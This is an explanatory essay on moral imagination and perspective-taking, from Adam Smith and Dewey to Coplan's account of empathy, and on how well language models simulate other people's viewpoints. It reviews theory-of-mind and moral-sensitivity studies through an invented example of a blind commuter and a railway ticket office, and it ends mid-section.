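# Can Language Models Take Another Person's Perspective in Moral Reasoning? Role Simulation and Moral Imagination

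## What ethicists mean by imagining another person's point of view

Moral imagination is the ability to see a situation as others see it and to find options that the first description of it left out. Philosophers have written about it under various names since the eighteenth century, and psychologists and business ethicists took it up later. Much of it consists of perspective-taking, or representing a situation as another person perceives, values and experiences it. A nurse does this when working out why a patient keeps refusing a scan, and a planner does it when asking how a new bus timetable looks to someone on night shifts.

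In recent years people have also given this work to large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue whatever text they receive. Role simulation means having such a model write as a specified person or kind of person. The description of that person or role is called the persona, and it may run from one line to several pages. The resulting first-person accounts are fluent and sometimes moving. Whether producing them counts as perspective-taking depends on what perspective-taking requires, and ethicists disagreed about that long before language models existed.

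### Changing places with the sufferer

The Scottish philosopher Adam Smith opened *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) by arguing that we have no direct experience of what other people feel. In the first chapter, *Of Sympathy*, he wrote that if our brother is on the rack while we are at ease, we cannot learn what he suffers from our own senses. We can only imagine it, by placing ourselves in his situation and conceiving what we would feel there, and we then begin to feel a weaker version of it. Smith called this "changing places in fancy with the sufferer". He thought it also explained physical reactions, such as the way a crowd writhes and twists while watching a dancer on a slack rope.

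Smith called the result sympathy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* notes that this word now often means a response to someone's suffering that leads to help. Most writers today would call Smith's process empathy. It mattered to ethics because Smith based moral approval on it. In his account, approving of someone's grief or resentment means imagining their circumstances and finding that we go along with the feeling.

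Sympathy depends mostly on knowing the other person's circumstances. A furious man tends to turn bystanders against him, because they do not know what provoked him but can see whom he threatens. Even a person in open grief arouses little sympathy until the observer knows what has happened.

Smith then listed cases in which the observer feels something that the other person does not. Someone who has lost his reason may laugh and sing, while the onlooker feels anguish because he imagines being in that condition and still able to judge it with his present mind, which Smith admitted is perhaps impossible. A mother imagining her sick infant's suffering combines the infant's discomfort with her own terror about what the illness may lead to. People pity the dead for the cold and dark of the grave. Smith did not consider these cases mistakes. He used them as evidence that sympathy comes more from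 the situation than from seeing the other person's emotion. But they are mistaken as guides to what another person's life is like, because they show the observer only how he would feel himself.

Near the end of the book, Smith described the act differently. He argued that a man who condoles with a bereaved father imagines being that father, not losing his own son: "I not only change circumstances with you, but I change persons and characters." He was responding, in *Of Those Systems Which Deduce the Principle of Approbation from Self-Love*, to followers of Thomas Hobbes who traced moral feeling to self-interest. If the man imagined losing his own son, his grief might be for himself. Smith added that a man can sympathise with a woman in labour, though he cannot imagine suffering her pains in his own person.

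Current writers distinguish self-oriented perspective-taking, which is imagining oneself in another's circumstances, from other-oriented perspective-taking, which is imagining being that person, with their history and values. Smith needed the other-oriented kind to answer Hobbes, but most of his examples describe the self-oriented kind.

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied how moral reasoning develops from childhood, used the exchange of places as a test of fairness. He called it ideal role-taking and put it at the top of his sequence of stages. The reasoner imagines being each person in the situation in turn and considers the claims that each could make. He then supposes that he does not know which of these people he is, asks which claims he would still uphold, and acts on those. Kohlberg's standard case concerns a man who can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug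 he cannot afford. The wife could still press her claim to live after imagining herself as the druggist, but the druggist could not still press his claim to the price after imagining himself as the wife. One person can do all of this reasoning alone. The procedure also takes the choice between stealing and not stealing as given, and it has no step for seeking a third option.

### Finding what else could be done

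Carol Gilligan, a psychologist who had worked with Kohlberg, reported in *In a Different Voice* (1982) how an eleven-year-old girl answered the same dilemma. The girl thought the husband should not steal but might borrow the money or talk the matter through with the druggist. She scored low on Kohlberg's scheme, but she had imagined alternatives to stealing, which many ethicists regard as the other half of moral imagination.

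John Dewey, the American pragmatist, gave the fullest early account of that half. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he described deliberation as a "dramatic rehearsal" of competing lines of action. It starts when habits and impulses conflict and block action. The person then imagines acting on each in turn, following the act into the situations it would lead to and seeing what would hinder it or unexpectedly help it there. Deliberation ends when the person imagines a line of action, or some new combination, that can go ahead unobstructed. The advantage over acting in the world is that an imagined act can be taken back. Dewey was opposing the utilitarian picture of a person who adds up expected pleasures and pains. In a later chapter, he wrote that deliberation serves to resolve entanglements in what people are already doing, rather than to work out where the most advantage lies.

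Rehearsal can go wrong when one object fills the imagination and leaves no room for alternatives. Dewey called a choice made in that state unreasonable. He argued that sympathy must be combined with curiosity, caution and respect for other people's freedom, or it declines into "maudlin sentiment and meddling interference", but he did not recommend less feeling as the cure. On this view, a vivid account of one person's distress can make a decision worse if the person deciding considers nothing else.

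Steven Fesmire's chapter on Dewey's moral philosophy, *Ethics reconstructed*, distinguishes two aspects of imagination that work together: empathetic projection into the lives of others, and seeing a present situation in light of what is possible. Dewey held that without empathy, a person would have no reason to deliberate and nothing to deliberate with. Fesmire uses coffee as an example. The migratory songbirds he enjoys in summer are declining, partly because growers planting coffee have cleared the trees where the birds spend the winter. Coffee drinkers can't see this connection in the cup, but once they make it, they can recognize options they hadn't seen before, from buying shade-grown beans to supporting habitat protection in trade agreements.

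Two later writers did much to popularize the phrase "moral imagination." Mark Johnson, an American philosopher, drew on cognitive science in *Moral Imagination* (1993) to argue that people understand moral situations through metaphors, typical cases and stories far more than by deduction from rules. For Johnson, moral imagination is largely the ability to see the possible ways of acting in a situation and foresee the help and harm each would bring. Patricia Werhane applied the idea to business ethics. In her view, decent managers do wrong less from bad intent than from seeing a situation only through the habits of their industry. *Moral Imagination in the 21st Century* (Werhane and Bevan, 2025) describes how performance targets and "the way things are done" keep managers from noticing morally relevant facts, including the perspectives of overlooked stakeholders, or affected parties (anyone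 whose interests a decision affects, whether or not anyone consults them). The remedy is to step outside the usual model of the situation and then invent options beyond the usual two.

One of their cases is the British Post Office, which for years prosecuted branch operators over shortfalls caused by faults in Fujitsu's accounting software. Managers who assumed that the software was right had a ready explanation for every operator who protested. The case supports Werhane's argument well because the operators gave their own account of events, which anyone willing to doubt the software could have considered.

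Werhane and Bevan differ somewhat in emphasis. Werhane treats moral imagination mainly as a mental capacity for reframing. Bevan holds that ethics comes out of encounters with other people, through dialogue and story, and that one person's reasoning is not enough. Kohlberg's solitary reasoner would therefore fit Werhane's account better than Bevan's.

So the term covers two abilities, seeing a situation as others see it and finding options outside the given frame. A person may have one without the other, so evidence of one is weak evidence of the other. Adam Morton notes in *Empathy and Imagination* that it is controversial how the many activities people call imagining are related, and how unified the underlying capacities are. A mediator might be able to voice every party's grievance but see only the two settlements already proposed. Or a designer might produce ten ingenious schemes and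 misjudge the users of all of them.

### Coplan's three conditions for empathy

The word "empathy" entered English in 1909 as a translation of the German *Einfühlung* and has since acquired many meanings. Reiljan (2016), in *From Defining Empathy to Mapping Empathy*, lists eleven phenomena that researchers have called empathy, from catching a stranger's mood to merely recognizing that other people have minds. To reduce the ambiguity, the philosopher Amy Coplan deliberately defines the word narrowly in *Will the Real Empathy Please Stand Up?* (2011). She reserves it for an imaginative process in which an observer simulates another person's psychological states, in that person's situation, while clearly distinguishing self from other.

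Kidder, D'Cruz and Varshney (2024), in *Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception*, describe empathy in terms of three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The first is affective matching, in which the observer shares the other person's feeling to some degree. Matching alone is only emotional contagion, as when someone who missed a joke cheers up at the sound of strangers laughing at it. The second is other-oriented perspective-taking, the effort to understand how this person's history and present circumstances lead them to think and feel as they do. The third is self-other differentiation, in which the observer keeps their own identity and commitments throughout, without getting lost in the other's point of view.

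Self-oriented perspective-taking fails the second condition, and Coplan calls it "pseudo-empathy". She allows that it sometimes gives real understanding of another person, but only when the two people have a great deal in common or when almost anyone would respond to the situation in much the same way. Most people would respond similarly to getting a hand caught in a car door, for example, but responses vary more in most of the situations that people disagree about morally.

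Other researchers dispute nearly every part of this account. Reiljan argues that another definition will not bring order to a field that already has several, and that Coplan's sets the standard for successful empathy too high. *Towards a Clear and Fair Conceptualization of Empathy* (Bollen, 2023) records disagreement about the role of feeling and about the self-other distinction. Coplan warns against projecting one's own experience onto another person, which Bollen calls proximism. Bollen adds the opposite error, distantism, which is overestimating the difference between two people and so missing what they share. Bollen is mainly concerned with autism research, which has given far less attention to non-autistic people's difficulty in understanding autistic people than to the reverse. But both errors can occur between any two people, and someone who avoids assuming that a stranger is just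 like them may go on to assume that the stranger is nothing like them. There is serious doubt about how well people avoid either error.

### A ticket office, an app and a blind commuter

In an invented example, a town council plans to close the staffed ticket office at its railway station and sell tickets through a phone app. The councillors' briefing paper gives two options, closing the office or continuing to pay for it. One councillor, who is sighted, is worried about blind passengers and asks herself how she would manage without sight. She shuts her eyes and imagines a phone screen with no buttons to feel, the noise of the concourse and the platform edge somewhere ahead. She concludes that blind people could not use the app at all and that the office must stay open for their sake.

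Ruth, who is also invented, has been blind from birth and has commuted from the station for eleven years. She uses her phone all day with a screen reader, software that reads the display aloud, and would rather buy a ticket that way than stand in a queue. She doesn't object to the app, but she does object to a station with no staff, because she would miss the clerk. The loudspeakers are hard to make out, so he tells her when her train has moved to another platform, and he calls ahead so that someone meets her where she changes trains. She is also tired of hearing people give her blindness as the reason for leaving things as they are.

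The councillor meant well, but she identified the wrong loss. She imagined having gone blind that morning, with a sighted person's habits and none of Ruth's skills, much as Smith's onlooker imagines losing his reason while still having it. Had she grasped Ruth's view, she might have seen the option, missing from the paper, of closing the counter and putting the clerk on the platform. Dewey's kind of rehearsal would then have tested this plan in imagination, where finding a problem is much less harmful than finding it in February. If the clerk goes home at six and Ruth's train gets in at seven, for example, the plan fails her every evening.

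The example stipulates Ruth's opinions, but somebody would have to find out what a real commuter thinks. Ruth is also only one person. Another blind passenger, who lost his sight at seventy and does not own a smartphone, might fear exactly what the councillor feared.

### The parts of the task

Based on the example and the accounts behind it, a person or a simulation would have to do five things to imagine another person's point of view. Any one of these can fail while the others succeed, so each needs its own evidence.

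1. Noticing who is affected. The council's paper mentioned passengers and money. It left out the clerk, the people who pay in cash and the visitor whose phone has run out of charge. Werhane's unnoticed stakeholders belong here, as do Fesmire's songbirds, since nobody can take the perspective of someone who has not crossed their mind.

2. Representing their view. This means producing an account of the change as it looks from that person's position, including what they would pay attention to and what they would shrug off. The councillor did represent a view, but it was her own with the lights out.

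3. Getting the person right. A view can be detailed, coherent and false. A speech in which Ruth dreads the app might persuade everyone in the council chamber and would still misreport her. Both of Bollen's errors are failures at this point, and more vividness corrects neither of them. What corrects them is information about the person.

4. Keeping one's own judgement. This is Coplan's third condition carried over to decisions. Kidder and colleagues discuss people who plead that their case is an exception to the usual rule. Someone who makes an honest effort to see the matter from the pleader's side may end by accepting the plea, by judging it to be special pleading, or by being unable to tell. A councillor who speaks for Ruth and agrees with her, then speaks for the treasurer and agrees with him, has no judgement left to vote with.

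5. Letting the view bear on the decision. Suppose, as Kidder and colleagues do, that a lender approves or rejects applicants by picking 0 or 1 at random. An applicant whose unusual circumstances deserved an exception might get the loan, but only by luck, because those circumstances played no causal role in the result. A council that listens to Ruth and then votes exactly as it would have voted anyway, whatever she had told it, has treated her in much the same way. She need not win. What she had to offer must have been able to make a difference.

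Finding options outside the frame has no separate number because it happens at two of these points. When we notice a person, we may see an option that nobody had written down, and a person's view often changes a decision by leading to a new option, as with the clerk on the platform.

Philosophers dispute whether feeling is a sixth part of taking another person's perspective. Smith thought that imagining another's pain makes us feel some of it, and Coplan holds that empathy requires affective matching, or sharing the other person's emotion. Reiljan rejects that requirement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers in the phenomenological tradition reject the whole idea that minds resonate with one another. It seems the councillor could learn exactly what Ruth objects to, weigh it fairly and change her vote without feeling any distress herself. Some philosophers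 would say she had then done all the imagining that is morally required of her, while others would say she had understood Ruth's position but not yet taken Ruth's perspective.

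## How a language model produces another person's viewpoint

When someone asks a language model to speak as Ruth, the model generates her speech the same way it generates any other text, with no separate part built specifically for imagining people. The user describes a persona and a situation in the prompt, which is the text the model receives. The model estimates which words are likely to come next, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the speech is finished.

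### From a persona to a speech

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a conditional probability distribution:

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₙ)

Each w is a token, meaning a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The tokens w₁ to wₙ are all the text so far, wₙ₊₁ is a candidate for the next token, and the bar means "given". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities.

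For a whole speech the steps multiply. If c is the persona, s the situation and y₁ to yₘ the tokens of the speech, then:

P(y₁, …, yₘ | c, s) = P(y₁ | c, s) × P(y₂ | c, s, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | c, s, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Every factor depends on the persona and any words already drawn, so the persona affects every word of the response. The probabilities also depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusted until the model predicted a vast body of human writing well.

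Suppose the prompt sets out the council's plan for the ticket office and ends with an unfinished sentence, "What worries me most is the". The probabilities for the next word might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Persona in the prompt | "app" | "platform" | "cost" | anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blind commuter | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Ruth, blind from birth, who uses a screen reader all day | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
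| The council's treasurer | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

With the first persona, six in ten speeches start with the app, and the simulated commuter probably goes on to complain that the screen has no buttons to feel. Two in ten start with the platform, and that word makes loudspeakers and missing staff likely topics later in the speech. The same prompt can therefore produce commuters with different complaints. The longer description in the second row makes a complaint about the app less likely, because people who use screen readers all day seldom write that they cannot use a phone.

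Neither description mentions that the clerk calls ahead to the station where Ruth changes trains. A model might still come up with it, since station staff often do this for blind passengers, but it would be guessing about this clerk. Whatever a simulation gets right about Ruth comes from the prompt, from regularities in the training text or from luck. (For whole social groups, those regularities can be outsiders' impressions.)

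### A performer without a script

Shanahan and colleagues proposed describing chatbots as role-players. The chatbot they describe starts from a hidden preamble that introduces a helpful assistant and gives sample dialogue. The most likely continuation is whatever someone fitting that description would say, so the model in effect plays the part. This lets people talk about a chatbot's beliefs and wishes as they would talk about a character's, without claiming that the network has them.

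They point out that the comparison with an actor is imperfect, because an actor studies a part beforehand. A language model is more like an improviser whose character is still undecided. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who has thought of an object should stick to it. A chatbot may say it has thought of one, but it generates each answer on the spot, consistent with its earlier answers. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers.

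The details of a simulated Ruth's life are undecided in the same way. If a councillor asks where she changes trains, the model may name one town, then name another when the reply is regenerated. Running the prompt many times would show which details the description determines and which the model is making up, although a detail that appears every time may still be false. Shanahan and colleagues note that a model could fix its object in advance by writing it in a hidden monologue. Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, so they could settle Ruth's history first, but they would still draw it from the same distribution.

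This account was mainly about the base model, the network after it has learned to predict text. Developers then adjust its parameters further in post-training, for example toward replies that human raters or another model rate highly. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) says that post-training teaches the model to answer as one persona, usually an AI assistant, which it voices somewhat as a novelist voices a character. A chatbot asked for Ruth's view is therefore playing an assistant who is playing Ruth. Because post-training changes the parameters, it can also change the probabilities for every other persona.

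It is hard to tell how much each stage contributes. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) questioned GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and six other models about their ethics and gave them five classic dilemmas. They think post-training probably explains the models' caution, politeness and explicit concern about harm, while the ability to assemble several perspectives more plausibly comes from the original training on human writing. If so, when a chatbot plays Ruth, the opinions it gives her would come mostly from the original training, and her politeness from post-training. But Neuman and colleagues could not separate the two stages experimentally, because the companies do not publish enough about either.

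### Keeping track of what a character knows

A faithful simulation of Ruth must leave out anything Ruth has not heard. Suppose the prompt includes a confidential note, which Ruth has not seen, saying that the clerk's job ends in March. The note affects the probability of every word in her speech, and the formula does not prevent the simulated Ruth from complaining about the job ending.

Theory of mind is the ability to track what other people know, believe and want. Psychologists often test it with false-belief stories. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally still believes the marble is in the basket says that Sally will look there. In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave such stories to several language models and concluded that the best one, a version of GPT-3.5, performed about as well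 as nine-year-olds.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered Kosinski's stories and got very different results. In one original, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a 99% probability of completing the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave "chocolate" 95%. The figure was 98% when the story said that Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. The model gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, even though he had moved it himself.

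Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than an average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized answers rather than learned to multiply. On this view, GPT-3.5 had learned what false-belief stories usually look like. Ullman expected later models to pass the altered tests but held that passing would not be conclusive, because people judge whether something has a mind partly by the process that produced its behaviour.

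Later that year, Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, tried to get better answers with SimToM, a method that uses two separate prompts. The first gives the model the story and asks which events a particular character knows about. The second gives it only those events and asks the question. In their example, a woman fills a cup with whole milk, and a man swaps it for oat milk without her seeing. A model given the whole story often answers "oat milk" when asked what she believes she served. Once the first step has removed the swap, the second prompt mentions only whole milk.

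Wilf and colleagues took the two stages from the simulation theory of mind, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman and others developed. In this theory, we understand other people by imagining that we have their beliefs and desires, then using our own mental processes to see what follows. According to its main rival, theory-theory, we instead reason from commonsense rules about how minds work.

Two collections of stories, BigToM and ToMi, served as the test. The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo on false-belief questions, where guessing would score 50%, show which part of the method mattered:

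| Procedure | BigToM | ToMi |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked directly | 41.0% | 67.3% |
| Model told to reason step by step | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| SimToM, two prompts | 70.5% | 81.0% |
| Both SimToM steps in one prompt | 50.8% | 58.8% |
| Two prompts, the first asking for general reasoning | 37.3% | 31.8% |
| SimToM with people doing the first step | 96.0% | 96.0% |

The gain came from working out what the character knew and withholding everything else, since splitting the work across two prompts did not help by itself (fifth row). When people worked out what the character knew, the model answered almost perfectly, so most of its remaining errors came from that step. Gains varied across models. GPT-4's score rose from 25.5% to 87.8% on ToMi, but it was already near its limit on BigToM, where it did slightly better with step-by-step reasoning.

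SimToM implements only part of simulation theory. It deletes sentences from a story whose narrator knows everything, whereas real perspective-taking usually requires inferring things nobody has written down. Wilf and colleagues also tested it on 30 questions from a dataset about everyday situations. When asked why someone had not answered a message, GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly gave schoolwork as the reason, based on a passing mention of studying. In other cases, its output included an invented premise and a detailed perspective built on it. In the ticket office example, SimToM could keep the confidential note out of Ruth's speech, but it could not supply her reasons for valuing the clerk.

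### How newer models do

SimToM is now mostly of historical interest, because newer models often carry out its first step unprompted. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) found that a Claude model did this in its written reasoning, working out what each character believed about the others before answering. Researchers have also moved away from hiding information from the model. *PICTURE* (2026) describes a prompt that leaves the whole story in view and has the model state what the character does not know. This prompt improved results on false-belief tasks by 7.3% over earlier prompting methods.

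De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, in case the originals were in newer models' training data. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with and without its reasoning step. The models that reasoned got most of the label stories right, including the one with a transparent container, and all of them passed when someone had told the character about the move. But nearly all of them failed two alterations of the cat story in which anyone coming back into the room could see the object, either because the containers were transparent or because it sat on top of them. GPT-5 got half marks on the transparent version, and every other score on the two was zero.

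De Haan and colleagues suggest that these two versions require picturing the scene, which is easy for people and hard for a system that works with text. Another possible explanation is that Claude mistook the stories for the standard test. In its reasoning on one of the failed stories, Claude called it "a classic false belief task" and gave the classic answer, which is much the error that Ullman described. Older benchmark results that they reprint also fit this explanation. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered every false-belief question in one set correctly but only 36% of the true-belief questions, where the character is right about the facts. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length first, scored 38.5% on the false-belief questions and 80.5% on the true-belief ones. Some of the improvement on false beliefs may therefore come from a tendency to assume that characters are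 mistaken. A simulation with that tendency might portray Ruth as unaware of something that every regular passenger knows.

Games test perspective-taking differently, because players have to act on their guesses about someone else. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared models and people in repeated games against computer opponents that adapted to them. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit the opponent and did better than the human players. In the other game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 did about as well as people in this game, and so did the older GPT-4.1 when prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing. The same prompt also raised the earnings of Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek, although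 DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. So a better result after a perspective-taking step doesn't prove that the model predicted the other party correctly.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points above the human participants on false-belief tasks that require planning and action, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21 points below them. By late 2026 all of these models have successors. The results already rule out any general claim that language models cannot track beliefs, but the failures on the cat story are a reason to test each new model with unpublished stories.

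### What researchers find inside the models

To test whether a model tracks each character's beliefs separately, which correct answers alone cannot show, researchers record its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read information from those numbers. They can also change the numbers and see whether the model's answer changes.

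In 2024 Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the activations of two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The probes could detect what the protagonist of a false-belief story believed and, separately, what was true in the story. Pushing the activations in the directions the probes had found changed the models' answers, so the models were probably using this information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, interprets the experiment as a sign that the models represent the distinction between self and other. That seems too generous, because distinguishing a character's knowledge from the reader's is only a small part of what Coplan means by self-other differentiation, which also includes keeping one's own commitments.

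*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) identifies much of the procedure a model uses to track what characters believe, mainly in Meta's Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model tags each person, container and drink as first or second in order of mention, and stores each drink's tag with the tags of its person and container. When asked about Carla and her container, the model finds the matching tags, uses them to identify the second drink, and then retrieves the word "coffee". If the story says that Bob can watch Carla, the model uses a further link to add what she knows to what Bob knows.

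They tested this by copying the model's activations from a second story into its run on the original. The second story had the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, and its correct answer was "tea", the drink mentioned first. When they copied activations from the middle layers, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for the original question and did not appear in the second story. The copied activations must have carried something like "the first drink mentioned", which in the original story was beer. Copying from later layers gave "tea", because by then the model had already retrieved the word.

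This is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models only match word patterns, if that means going from familiar phrases to the answers that usually follow them. In these stories, the model stores who did what and looks it up. This is also evidence about process, which Ullman had said test scores could not provide. But the stories have only two characters and follow a template, and Prakash and colleagues examined only cases the model had answered correctly. They also describe the lookup as a general method for recalling information from a text, so the model may handle Carla's belief much like any other fact linked to her name. A sceptic could say this is record-keeping and has nothing specially to do with minds, though it is not obvious that people always do more when they answer such questions.

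Findings on emotions are similar. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic identified patterns of activation for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These patterns depend on the meaning of a passage as well as its vocabulary. In one prompt, a user says that they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Changing one digit of the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, strengthened the pattern for "terrified" in the model's later layers.

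In conversations between two people, the model used one set of patterns for the speaker's emotions and a nearly unrelated set for the other person's. Neither set was specific to the AI assistant. Replacing the human and the assistant with two generic characters gave almost the same patterns, which fits the view of the assistant as one more role. In a text about one person who was calm and another who was not, the pattern for calm returned when the word "her" later referred to the calm person.

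Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting record of each character's emotional state but did not find a convincing one. A probe trained to detect it did well on most of its test dialogues, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. They think the model may recover a character's feelings from earlier text when the next words depend on them. If so, a simulated Ruth would have no continuing mood, and the model would work out her feelings again each time they affected what came next.

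The researchers say that none of this implies that the model feels anything, and philosophers disagree about whether predicting a person's words can amount to imagining that person. A more practical limitation is that these experiments looked only for what characters believe about drinks and containers, or which emotion fits a passage. The councillor could have passed most such tests about Ruth, because her mistake was about what Ruth cared about, and none of the experiments looked for a separate record of each character's values.

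## Noticing people and options that the question leaves out

People who use a language model for role simulation, including those who set up panels of roles, usually tell it which roles to play. A council that wants to know how closing a ticket office would affect passengers might ask for a blind commuter, a pensioner and a parent with a pushchair. The council has then identified the affected people itself, and the model's skill at playing them won't add anyone the council missed, such as the ticket clerk.

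Moral imagination includes making that list and questioning the options given, such as the council's choice between closing the office and paying for it. To test whether models can do either, researchers have to give them tasks in which something important is missing from the question or easy to overlook in it.

### Moral details among irrelevant ones

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) use the term moral sensitivity for the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. They argue that most test stories cannot measure this ability because the writer has already picked out those features. The writer leaves out irrelevant details, uses verbs such as "steal" and "lie", and ends with a choice between two actions. Readers also expect a story to mention things for a reason, so any detail left in looks important.

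*Beyond Verdicts*, by three of the same researchers (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar), surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated models' ethical competence. Almost all used stories prepared in this way. Twenty-three assessed moral sensitivity, though some did so only indirectly, by checking how a model's answers changed when the story changed. Three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Only one gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find what mattered.

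Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments with six models. The first used twelve stories from published datasets and papers, including Kohlberg's case of the husband and the druggist. Each model named up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance and gave reasons for each. It then recommended an action and listed what other information would be useful. Twenty-two members of the public answered the same questions about three stories each. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

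The researchers converted these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. With the public's score set at zero, a language model with score β has this chance of winning a comparison against a human answer:

P(win) = e^β / (1 + e^β)

The second experiment used twelve stories from an unpublished collection, with morally loaded words removed and irrelevant details included. In one, a volunteer called Ethan visits a home to see whether a cat could live there. The story mentions recent rain, a passing train and Ethan's height. It also mentions three young children, all thin and in threadbare clothes, who try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and tells his boss what he saw, and she tells him not to tell anyone else. Most readers would worry about the children, although Ethan wasn't sent to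 assess them. In another story, a woman must decide what to do about her sister, who is in a coma on a breathing machine. The only sign of another patient is the doctors' passing remark that the machine is also needed elsewhere.

These were the scores for identifying morally relevant features:

| Model | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | no significant difference |
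| o1 | 0.24 | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

GPT-4o's 0.33 means it had a 58% chance of beating the human answer, and Claude's −0.35 gave it a 41% chance. On the published stories, no model did significantly worse than the public at any of the five tasks. On the new stories, three models were worse at identifying features, and two of those, Claude and Gemini, were also worse at weighing them. No model differed significantly from the public at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Professional philosophers, whom the researchers added for the second experiment, did no better than the public at any task.

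The comparison somewhat favoured the humans, because the researchers used the best of several human answers to each story but the first answer from each model. They did this in both experiments, so it does not explain why the models lost their lead in the second. The irrelevant details may explain it. But the published stories may also have been in the models' training data, and the second experiment removed that advantage when it added the irrelevant details. The judges also changed, from mostly North American to mostly British.

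All six models are now several generations old, so their scores are little evidence of how current ones would do. The design is still useful, but it was too easy in one respect, because the instructions told each model that it would answer questions about the moral aspects of a story. Ethan went to the house with questions about a cat and had no such cue to look for a moral issue.

### Scoring what a model notices

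*MOREBENCH* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers newer models and uses experts' checklists instead of the public's preferences. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios, with at least 20 per scenario. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed every list. The largest group, 39% of the criteria, concerns identifying the relevant considerations and underlying assumptions.

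The researchers tested 14 models on half the scenarios, and another language model checked their written reasoning against the lists. On average, the models satisfied 52.7% of the identifying criteria, compared with 81.1% of those for avoiding illegal or harmful advice. Scores varied widely between models, with a large Qwen3 model at 69.1%, GPT-5 at 55.9%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 52.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 32.1%. In a scenario about using AI for mental health assistance, the reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the patients, so a simulation that took its roles from that reasoning would have left them out too.

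It is hard to tell from these percentages how many affected people the models missed, because the identifying criteria also cover facts, values and assumptions. Some criteria also require little noticing. In one scenario, a therapist recommends medication that the user does not believe in, and a model can meet one criterion by briefly summarizing that dilemma, using only what the user has already said.

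The scores also depend on how much a model writes down. In several families, a smaller model scored higher overall than the largest one, and *MOREBENCH* suggests that smaller models spell out more of their reasoning, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. For closed models such as Gemini, the researchers could generally see only a generated summary of the reasoning, so Gemini 2.5 Flash may have considered the patients in a passage that the summary left out.

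### Adding options to a dilemma

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to change the choice itself, which neither of the previous two studies did. Their MoralAltDataset contains 307 dilemmas that each begin with two options. In 156 of them, which GPT-5 wrote from summaries of film plots, a person faces the conflict and the model advises them. The other 151 are situations that an AI agent might face at work, in fields such as healthcare, business and education.

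Every dilemma then gets two more options. A compromise keeps at least one core moral aim from each original option and states a rule for trading them off. A reframed alternative changes the conflict by introducing a new moral principle, bringing in an absent stakeholder, or changing the period or institutions under consideration. Each must be realistic, ethically defensible, and no longer than about 25 words.

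In the council's case, keeping the ticket counter open only at rush hour would be a compromise. Moving the clerk to the platform for Ruth's sake would be a reframed alternative that brings in a stakeholder.

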